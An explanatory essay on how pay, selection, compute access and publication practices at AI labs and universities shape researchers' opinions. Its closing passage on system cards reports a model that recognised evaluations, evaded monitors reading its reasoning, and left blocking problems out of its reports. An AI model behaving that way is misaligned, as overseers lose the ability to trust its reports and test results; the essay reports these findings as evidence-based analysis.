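To find out what changes after a move, the team compared academics who left for companies with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university. Both groups were willing to change jobs, which makes the comparison fairer than one with people who stayed put. The model measures changes on a logarithmic scale. Three years after the move, the estimate was −1.04 for papers and 1.84 for patents, which convert to percentages as follows:

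e^(−1.04) − 1 ≈ −65%

e^(1.84) − 1 ≈ +530%

Relative to researchers who changed universities, those who joined companies published about 65% fewer papers a year, obtained more than six times as many patents and saw their earnings rise by 63%. The rise in patents started from a low base, since the share of researchers with any patent in a given year went up by only six percentage points.

The method cannot remove every difference between the groups. Researchers who were tired of writing papers would be more likely to choose a company than another university, and would probably have published less wherever they went.

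The fall in papers also makes researchers' opinions harder to study. Most surveys recruit through published papers, so a professor who joins a company and stops publishing gradually drops off the mailing lists. Answers from these professors before and after the move would be the most useful.

Some academics earn money from companies without leaving their universities. Between 2001–2016 and 2017–2021, the share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% to 11.5%. The true figure is probably higher, because the records miss most consulting fees. A survey that classifies these people as academics therefore includes people with company pay in its academic group. Formal joint posts may have become less common since then, but the professors who spoke to Fortune (2025) disagreed about this.

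### What one accepted paper does to a career

Companies compete for researchers from the start of their careers. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tracked about 150,000 computer scientists who had published at conferences. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 26% were in tenure-track jobs three years later and 5% worked at six large firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft). For the 2020 graduates, the shares were 15% and 11%.

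Researchers with more AI papers were more likely to join these firms. This could mean that the firms look for people who publish, or that people who already want these jobs choose to publish at AI conferences. The ideal way to separate the two explanations would be to accept papers by lottery and see whether acceptance made their authors more likely to join the firms. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, comes fairly close to this and has made all its submissions, reviews and decisions public since 2017.

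ICLR's referees scored papers from 1 to 10, with 6 meaning marginal acceptance. Editors accepted more than 80% of papers that averaged above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. Decisions on papers between those scores were hard to predict and may have depended on which editor handled the paper. Miserocchi and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS in which a second editor rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

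They studied about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Accepted authors had better scores and were more likely to have worked at a top firm already, so a direct comparison with all rejected authors would be misleading. The team therefore estimated each author's probability of acceptance, p, from the referees' scores, the author's earlier jobs and papers, and characteristics such as age and education. They then gave each rejected author a weight of

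p / (1 − p)

A rejected author with an 80% chance of acceptance counts four times, while one with a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person. The team chose the probabilities so that the weighted group of rejected authors matched the accepted group's averages, including the typical score of their papers. The effect of acceptance is then a difference between two changes:

effect = (change in the share of accepted authors at top firms) − (same change among weighted rejected authors)

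Among authors who did not yet work at a top firm, having a paper accepted raised the chance of working at one by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. An accepted paper helped male students get jobs at top firms and female students get tenure-track jobs.

These estimates are reliable only if the recorded characteristics include everything that influenced both the editors' decisions and the authors' later careers. If editors spotted promising ideas that the referees had undervalued, some of the effect attributed to publication would be due to the ideas.

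The result shows that employers do part of the selecting, using research records. This can change the mix of opinions inside a company even if recruiters never ask candidates for theirs. Someone who submits to ICLR has usually already chosen to work on neural networks, and probably has a higher opinion of them than a computer scientist who chose another field.

Miserocchi and colleagues also found that people who joined top firms published less after the move. Five years on, they published about 57% fewer papers than those who had taken tenure-track jobs, close to the Census-based estimate despite the different data. Miserocchi and colleagues roughly estimate that the public record loses 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year as a result. They caution that researchers may publish more than usual just before a move, to attract an offer, which would exaggerate the loss.

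Evidence about the quality of the remaining papers is mixed. High-impact AI papers became more common among researchers who joined top firms, but their high-impact work in other areas declined. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that novelty and impact both tended to fall after researchers moved to industry.

### The professors who moved in 2026, and two who declined

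More recent departures came too late to be included in either dataset. Jelani Nelson, the head of computer science in Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department, joined Anthropic in July 2026 (新智元, *Anthropic CEO急了*, 2026). That same month, Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto professor, won the most prestigious award in mathematics and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, The Washington Post, 2026). The companies have also recruited economists and philosophers.

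张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* summarised a report by The Information, a technology news site, which named several more professors who had joined AI companies. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois went to Meta, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind on sabbatical.

*AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (爱范儿, 2026) cites The Atlantic's rough count of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. That total may include people who left their universities years ago, so it doesn't measure how fast professors are leaving now. The change among new graduates is better documented. According to Stanford HAI figures that 爱范儿 also cites, companies hired 40.9% of new AI PhDs in 2011 and 70.7% in 2022, while the share entering academia fell from 41.6% to 20%.

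Professors tend to explain these moves by the resources that companies offer. When Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined DeepMind, she said that research on frontier safety required data, compute and a budget. Joey Gonzalez, also at Berkeley, told The Information that most colleagues on leave at the labs will probably stay there, because returning to work with poorly equipped students would be hard. In The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026), Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, mentions compute, data and the prospect of the labs going public as attractions.

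These explanations may be sincere, but access to chips is a more respectable reason to leave a university than money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned staff that a growing number of people were joining for the pay and not for the company's mission, according to 新智元. If he is right, the selection effect is changing, since Anthropic's early recruits were more likely to have chosen it for its beliefs about AI.

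Some academics have turned the labs down. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) argue that as professors and students leave for what they call the "Silicon Tower", society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern AI. They acknowledge what they are giving up. Lab researchers use models months ahead of the public ones, and at OpenAI the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. Chandar and Frazier take for granted that insiders know more, and their argument is about who should hold that knowledge.

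*Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* advises universities against trying to match company salaries. If they did so with money from billionaires who back the technology industry, academic critics of the companies would gain the financial ties that they now mostly lack.

### Resignations and limits on speech

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take anyone's vested equity. Because the terms gave former employees a direct financial incentive to stay silent, their silence in those years is poor evidence that they were content.

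The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up such clauses, set up anonymous channels for concerns, and not punish staff who go public after other channels fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared did not involve breaking the law. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

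In February 2026 several researchers left the labs with public warnings. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a New York Times essay criticising its advertising plans, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote on leaving that "the world is in peril", CNN (2026) reported. Unlike Sharma, Hitzig objected to a business decision, which someone could do without expecting AI to become especially powerful.

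Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew far more attention. Coxon, then 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. MPR News reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (2026).

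Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarises Coxon's argument that researchers inside the labs see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon did not accuse his colleagues of letting money sway them. Their belief about competitors is also an incentive, but it comes from competition between companies and would exist even if the researchers were badly paid.

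More surprisingly, Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science work at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He also published a plan to keep building AI.

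Curi's account helps explain how employees can speak this openly. Elite researchers are scarce, so their employers need them, and the labs' policies largely leave them free to post their views. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised.

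This freedom has limits. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi presents the firings as a sign of how much dissent the company will tolerate, but OpenAI said the three had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Both accounts could be true, because a researcher who wants to support a warning with internal evidence has to use confidential information. A strict secrecy rule therefore restricts some criticism even if the company lets employees express any opinion.

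Some researchers also have more bargaining power than others. The labs hire from the same small pool of researchers, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), so a well-known scientist who falls out with one lab can probably join another. A junior engineer has less protection, as does anyone who, like Coxon, thinks all the leading labs are behaving badly and leaves the industry.

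### Telling incentives from selection

These cases show that lab pay does not silence everyone who receives it. Survey results also suggest that working for a company does not, in general, strongly affect what researchers say, because academics and ordinary company researchers mostly give similar answers. But ordinary company researchers do not have equity in a frontier lab, so incentives could still have a strong effect on researchers inside the labs.

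Public resignations cannot settle how pay and careers shape what researchers say, because the people who resign are not typical. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom think it reckless, and 40 of the 100 leave. The share of critics falls from 10% to 60 out of 960, or about 6%, although nobody has changed their mind. Outsiders will hear from some of the 40, but they will not know whether the other 60 stay for the money, hope to improve the company from within, or worry less than those who left.

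Hubinger's statement is just as hard to interpret. It might show that a senior employee can say what he thinks despite a large financial stake. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic has built its reputation on taking danger seriously, so a warning from its alignment lead does the company little harm. Readers would need to know what Hubinger thought before he joined, and what he would say in private, to choose between these explanations.

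Repeated interviews with the same researchers could help, because the four explanations for differences between the sectors predict different patterns over a career.

| Explanation | Before joining a lab | While employed there | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Views similar to other researchers' | Views or public statements shift, most among those with the most equity | Shift fades, especially after the person sells the shares |
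| Information | Views similar to other researchers' | Views shift after access to unreleased models | Shift lasts until the information is out of date |
| Selection | Views already different | Little change | Little change |
| Culture | Views similar to other researchers' | Views move gradually towards colleagues' | Shift fades slowly |

Suppose that future lab employees rate the statement "existing methods can produce AGI" at 3.4 out of 5 before they join and 3.9 two years later, while researchers who stay at universities go from 2.5 to 2.7. The two groups already differed by 0.9 before the move, which is a selection effect. The movers' rating then rises by 0.5 and the others' by 0.2, so the job itself accounts for the remaining 0.3. Incentives, information and culture could all contribute to that 0.3. Comparing confidential answers to the same questions with public posts would show how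 much of it is a change in what people say but not in what they believe.

The first interview would have to take place well before the job change. Akcigit and colleagues treat the year before a move as unreliable because people are already preparing for it, and Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who later joined companies published more AI papers before they moved. Opinions could also shift before a move, since a student who wants a job at a lab has reason to start thinking like the people who work there. The best comparison group would be researchers who declined an offer or narrowly missed getting one.

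A cheaper test, surveying accepted ICLR authors and similar rejected ones, would have too few people to show whether working at a top firm changes researchers' opinions. Acceptance moves only about 5 in every 100 authors into a top firm. Even if working there changed a person's rating by half a point, the average ratings of the two groups would differ by only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2, as in Field's survey, detecting that difference would take roughly 36,000 people in each group, and the whole ICLR sample had about 18,000.

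Share vesting dates would be more useful evidence, because contracts set them in advance, independently of developments in AI. If lab researchers became more critical, or resigned with warnings more often, just after their shares vested, money would be the most likely explanation. Coxon left two months before his shares were due to vest.

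## What does unequal access to compute do to research and opinion?

Professors who leave for frontier labs often say they went for the computing power. No university can train a frontier model on its own chips, but much AI research needs only a few chips. How much the shortage matters therefore depends on what a researcher wants to study.

### How long a frontier model would take on university chips

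A simple formula gives the length of a training run:

training days = total FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400)

Peak FLOP per second is a chip's speed under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it sustains in practice. Chips often run below their peak because they have to wait for data from memory or other chips. The last figure is the number of seconds in a day.

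Suppose a university group has eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that companies have used to train many language models. Each has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the eight chips together do

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP a day

xAI's Grok 4 model had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The group's eight chips would need nearly 5,000 years to complete it. A thousand H100s would need about 40 years, and 100,000 would need about five months.

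| Training run | FLOP | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10^21 | 6.5 days |
| Epoch AI's threshold for a large-scale model | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^23 | 6 years |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 1,000 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 5,000 years |

Estimates of this kind can be off by a factor of 30 or more (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, *AI leaders say they want transparency*, 2026). Even if Grok 4 took only a thirtieth of the estimate, the eight chips would need 165 years. Grok 4 may also have used more compute than most of its rivals. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and in many cases far less. That would still be out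 of reach for any ordinary university cluster.

Before the final training run, a lab also makes many smaller runs to find out which design and which data work best. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and projected that it would spend about $9 billion in 2025. A professor who could borrow the company's machines for one run would still lack the results of the experiments OpenAI used to decide what to train.

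Universities are better able to train small models than their reputation suggests. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues asked academics what hardware they had, then measured how long it would take to reproduce well-known models on it. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, had used 64 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that four GPUs could do the same job in 18 days with better settings, reducing the total from 192 GPU-days to 72. A doctoral student can plan a thesis around 18-day runs if the group does not need the GPUs for other work.

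### Which topics academics work on

Besiroglu and colleagues looked for the effect of this gap in the 25 largest sub-fields of machine learning, covering about 1.2 million publications. They counted words in abstracts that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU" and "large-scale", and compared 2012 with 2021. Where those words became 10% more common, the share of papers from purely academic teams tended to fall by 1.73%. The link was stronger in work on language, with falls of 2.18% for machine translation and 2.76% for language modelling.

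The broad word list includes "size", "memory" and "engineering", which authors also use when they aren't writing about large computers, although Besiroglu and colleagues report that other reasonable lists gave broadly the same results. A harder problem is that a falling share does not prove that academics left the topic. If academics write 80 of the 100 papers on a topic and companies then add 60, the academic share drops from 80% to 50% even if no academic has changed subject.

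Other figures in the same study are further evidence that academics really have retreated from the largest models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, company labs built 16 on their own and universities built one. At the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with company members reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. High-profile company papers on language often dealt with the engineering of large training runs, such as how to split a model across many chips or keep a run from failing. Top academic papers on language hardly covered these subjects.

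Universities may differ too much in their access to compute to be treated as one group. Besiroglu and colleagues note that Chinese research organisations built a notable share of the large models developed outside industry, and that state-sponsored labs such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had exceptional funding and compute. Non-profit institutions can evidently train large models if a government pays.

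Many academics turned instead to models that companies had already trained. Google released a language model called BERT in 2018 and let anyone download it. Studying it became a specialism, which researchers called "BERTology". The number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or closely related models rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Their share of all papers at the conference only doubled, from 1.4% to 2.8%, because the conference also grew.

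A ready-made model saves its users the cost of training and gives thousands of people the same model to test, which makes their results easier to compare. It also gives the company that released it some influence over what they study. Besiroglu and colleagues suspect that a popular model can become a standard and crowd out rival designs before anyone has developed them. Some questions also remain too expensive to study. A student can probe how a downloaded model represents grammar, but to learn how different training text would have changed the model, she would have to train it again, which she cannot afford to do with a large one.

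### Researchers who did not miss the chips

In a survey reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), AI researchers in the United States gave answers that contradict policymakers' frequent assumption that lack of compute is what holds academics back. The survey ran in the spring and summer of 2022 and drew 533 responses, 410 of them complete. Of the people who completed it, two-thirds worked in academia and 29% in industry.

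In a survey, 90% of researchers rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire people, and only about a fifth would first buy compute. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had not turned down any project for lack of compute in the previous two years.

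Academic and company researchers hardly differed in their answers about compute. Academics had spent less money on their most compute-intensive project, but reported about as many GPU-hours. More academics than company researchers said that their compute needs had grown faster than their access. But academics overall were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would keep them from contributing to AI over the next decade.

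The exception was people who already used a lot of compute. They worried more than light users, and the heaviest users in academia worried most. They also changed their plans for lack of compute more often, and were more likely to consider it an important reason to leave academia. Gelles and colleagues had too few respondents at the top of the range to draw firm conclusions about them, but these are the academics whose work most resembles that of a frontier lab.

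The finding that both sectors use similar amounts of compute is weaker than it looks. The survey counts GPU-hours, so an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new chip that does several times the work. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge this, but prefer hours to dollars because many academics use machines their university has already paid for, and may report the cost as zero. The survey also provides little evidence about frontier labs, since most of its industry respondents worked at companies with more than 500 employees, a category that could include banks and retailers as well as Google. If the team contacted all of the roughly 31,000 people on its lists, fewer than 2% replied.

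In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita offered the explanation that academics without much compute had long ago chosen subfields and projects that did not need it, so they no longer felt the lack. This fits well with the changes that Besiroglu and colleagues measured. Someone who gave up training language models in 2018 and now works on small robots can truthfully answer that compute does not limit her work. The survey covers how people feel about the research they do, but not what they would have done with more chips.

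Still, not every researcher who chooses projects that need little compute is settling for less. One respondent chose such projects deliberately and saw "several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas." One H100 running for a month does about 10^21 FLOP, enough to train a billion-parameter model on about 170 billion tokens. Theoretical work needs no model training, and a researcher can design a better test for existing models, or collect data on how people use them, with one chip or none.

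The survey's main weakness is its age. Its answers date from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when far fewer academics worked on large language models. Company spending has soared since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A repeat of the survey today might well find more academics worried.

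### From compute to opinion

Access to compute can affect what researchers believe because it affects the results they see in their own work. Many improvements to training are scale-dependent, meaning they do little or even some harm in small models and become more useful as models grow. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

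Eight H100s could finish the smaller training run overnight but would need a century for the larger one. A professor who tried the design at the smaller scale might reasonably conclude that it was hardly worth the trouble, while a lab engineer who tried it at the larger scale might just as reasonably call it a breakthrough. Researchers can partly get around this by training a series of small models and extrapolating with a scaling law, but the further they extrapolate, the more they depend on the trend continuing.

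Consistent with this account, Gelles and colleagues found that heavier users of compute were more likely to agree that it had driven AI progress over the past decade and would do so over the next. But causation could also run the other way, since people who already believe in large models have more reason to seek out chips and take jobs where they are plentiful.

Employees of frontier labs also see new models before anyone else. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a chart of the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such figures. The chart includes three models, dated August, September and November, that the company had not released. According to 机器之心, the November model scores well above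 Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on a combined measure of abilities.

Staff who worked with the August model had therefore known for at least three months about abilities that professors could only guess at. AI changes fast enough for a sensible forecast to go out of date in that time.

Outsiders also often don't know how much compute was used to train each model, which they need to forecast AI progress. Without those figures, they can't tell whether progress comes mostly from larger training runs, in which case shortages of chips and electricity will eventually slow it, or from better methods, in which case it could continue at speed. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that half of the notable models have no compute estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year.

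McCandlish's disclosure led one commenter on the forum LessWrong to revise his estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's models (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). He had earlier put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now concluded that several of them had probably used less than 10^26, and he changed his guesses about their size and design as well. He also noted that the statement covered only "most" of the Claude models, so the largest ones could have used more. A single forum user is thin evidence, but his response fits the information explanation, which predicts that people will change their minds when they learn what insiders already know.

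Like university researchers, company researchers outside the frontier labs do not see unreleased models, and some have no more chips than a professor. Any effect of compute and early access on opinion would therefore set frontier-lab staff apart from everyone else, including other company researchers. This is consistent with surveys in which company and university researchers closely agree, but differences in pay or in who joins the labs could also set frontier-lab staff apart.

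### What public chips, open models and new rules can achieve

The main American attempt to narrow the gap is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models from government agencies, universities and companies. It began as a pilot in January 2024, with partners such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot was to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is now becoming a permanent programme. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation announced an operations centre for the programme.

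The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center on a five-year, $35 million award. Its tasks include providing a single national portal, training and technical support, according to Bruch (2026), *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. In its first two and a half years, the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states.

The $35 million award would cover about eight hours of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because the award pays for staff and services while the partners supply the chips. But even the $2.25 billion that earlier proposals set aside for a national resource would cover only about three weeks. A programme of this size cannot let universities train frontier models, but it can give a group with no H100s the use of eight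 for a few weeks. That is enough for a model like Pythia-1B and most of the experiments researchers would want to run on it.

Gelles and colleagues warn that heavy users, who are the keenest to get more computing time, may claim most of any new supply and so widen the gap within academia. Besiroglu and colleagues would give priority to work that companies have little reason to fund, such as safety research, studies of how large models work internally, and models for neglected diseases or languages with few speakers. When researchers in the 2022 survey could pick several kinds of government help, 325 chose grants and 268 chose compute. Some doubted that government machines would stay up to date, and many wanted money they could spend as they saw fit.

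Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, proposes that universities lend one another time on idle research computers through NAIRR. He has a stake in the idea because he founded a company that works on this kind of shared computing. In his example, one team would use another's spare hours to test a model it had already built, which needs far less coordination than training a model across several campuses.

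Open-weight models help most academics more than any public computer has. When a company releases a model's weights (its trained parameters), others can run the model on their own machines, look inside it and train it further, without paying for the initial training, which is the most expensive step. In 2024, Epoch AI counted 81 large-scale models and found that almost half had downloadable weights, though most of these were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, well below the largest closed models. Open-weight models are now fairly close behind closed ones, at least in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model in that area, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

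A delay of half a year may not matter for a study of how language models reason, but it matters a lot in a dispute about what the newest models can do, because the academic will be testing a model the lab has already replaced. Universities also depend on companies to keep releasing model weights, and a company can stop whenever secrecy becomes more profitable.

Other proposals would change how the field judges research without changing the supply of chips. *Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), calls for benchmark tracks with a low limit on compute, mandatory comparisons with lightweight methods, and standard reporting of the compute and energy behind each result. It argues that neither cheaper hardware nor occasional cloud credits will solve the problem.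 Growth rates support the claim about hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, a university that doubles its computing power every year will have eight times as much after three years, while frontier models will use 125 times as much.

These rules would take little effort to adopt, and they address a complaint from academics in the 2022 survey. One respondent said that referees often reject papers for having too few experiments when the authors lacked the compute to run more. A separate track would let such papers compete with others produced with similar compute, but it might come to be seen as less prestigious, and ambitious students might avoid it. A conference can require compute figures only from people who submit papers, so a reporting rule would not cover a frontier lab that announces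 its model only in a blog post.

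## What do companies publish, and what do they keep back?

A frontier lab can announce a model in a blog post because it can sell the model without an editor's approval. Professors have less choice because their careers depend on papers, which should give enough detail for other groups to repeat the work. Credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, so academics also have a strong reason to publish quickly.

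Company researchers want credit too, and companies that let them publish can hire them more easily. But competitors can learn what worked from a paper. Publishing may also help criminals, give evidence to people suing over training data, or reveal a product before it is ready. Companies therefore often publish only part of what they know, which may help explain why professors who join them write far fewer papers.

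Academics also keep things back. They seldom publish failed experiments, and many hide a promising idea until they have a paper on it. But an academic who announces a result and refuses to explain the method gets little credit for it, while a company can sell a model without explaining how it works.

### From staged release to publication delays

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news in bulk. Over the next nine months it released larger versions one at a time while watching for misuse, a procedure known as staged release. Anima Anandkumar, who worked at both the California Institute of Technology and the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work.

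By August two recent Brown University graduates had trained their own copy of the largest GPT-2 model. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is consistent with the critics' view that the model was never very dangerous, but also with OpenAI's view that people needed time to prepare. OpenAI had at least published a paper describing GPT-2's design and size, which made the copy possible.

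OpenAI withheld much more about GPT-4. Its technical report of March 2023 gave test scores but left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety but did not explain which details it withheld for which reason. Academics could pay to use GPT-4, but they could not repeat the work or find out which of OpenAI's choices had made it better than earlier models.

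Google DeepMind had a reputation for publishing more freely than its rivals. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. Google DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. The best closed models have recently led open-weight ones in cybersecurity by about six months, so a delay of that length could protect much of a method's commercial value.

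For a broader measure, a team from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Princeton created the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. It scores companies on what they disclose about 100 aspects of how they build their models, how the models work and how people use them. The best of the first ten companies scored only 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

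Part of the fall comes from the criteria and companies added to the index. The image generator Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI, both newcomers, scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that neither shares any information about its training data or its models' risks. But without those two, the average for the remaining 11 companies would still be only about 45.

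In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the leading American labs, scored near the middle. The index team suspects that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed much more than the other nine. They averaged about five times as many points on questions about how they build their models, including the data they use. Business customers may insist on knowing where the data came from because they could face legal trouble over it.

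The index measures what companies disclose, so a company could score well for describing a dangerous model in detail. Its researchers can also move between universities and companies. Kevin Klyman, who worked on the 2025 edition, took a job at Google that October. The team had already finalized the scores, and he left the project.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, this included data on the jobs that AI might replace. Wired relied on four anonymous sources, who said the change had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team.

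One of the two, Tom Cunningham, left in September and joined METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes his farewell message, which described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Wired also obtained an internal message in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that OpenAI should build solutions as well as point out problems, because it was putting AI into the world. That is a reason to do more than publish, but it doesn't explain why a company would withhold a finding. OpenAI denied that it had become more guarded.

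Cunningham's message is stronger evidence than the anonymous claims, because he wrote it to colleagues who knew the facts. But he described pressure on the team, and no suppressed paper has emerged, so outsiders can't judge what the public missed.

OpenAI has since published research on jobs. In April 2026 its economists estimated that 18% of US jobs were at relatively high risk of elimination in the near term, according to Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*. They expected most of those jobs to change or grow in number rather than disappear. That conclusion was fairly reassuring, so the study is a weak test of whether OpenAI would publish bad news. OpenAI also brings in university economists part-time to lead their own projects.

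A better safeguard would be to register each study publicly before collecting the data, as many academic economists do with experiments. Outsiders could then see which studies never led to a paper.

### What a system card contains

Most frontier labs now publish a system card with each major model. The format grew out of the model card, a short standard description of a model's intended uses and its error rates for different groups of people. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in 2019. System cards can run to more than 100 pages. A typical one reports benchmark scores, the results of tests for deception and for whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and the safeguards the company has added. It seldom gives the model's size or much detail about the training data.

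A scientific paper addresses a question and describes the method so that others can repeat it. A system card reports dozens of tests on one product and explains why the company considers it safe enough to release. The company chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to include. It may invite outside groups to run some, but no referee can reject the card or demand another experiment.

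Customers can repeat some of the tests on the released model, but not those that the company ran on an earlier version or with the safeguards removed. The company also decides when to publish. In spring 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing its model card.

Even so, some system cards, such as OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra, contain findings that reflect badly on the company. According to passages that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings undermine OpenAI's own safety evidence. For example, a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts.

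When OpenAI announced the model, it also acknowledged that in two tests the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave out problems that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. The two models scored about the same on most other alignment tests.

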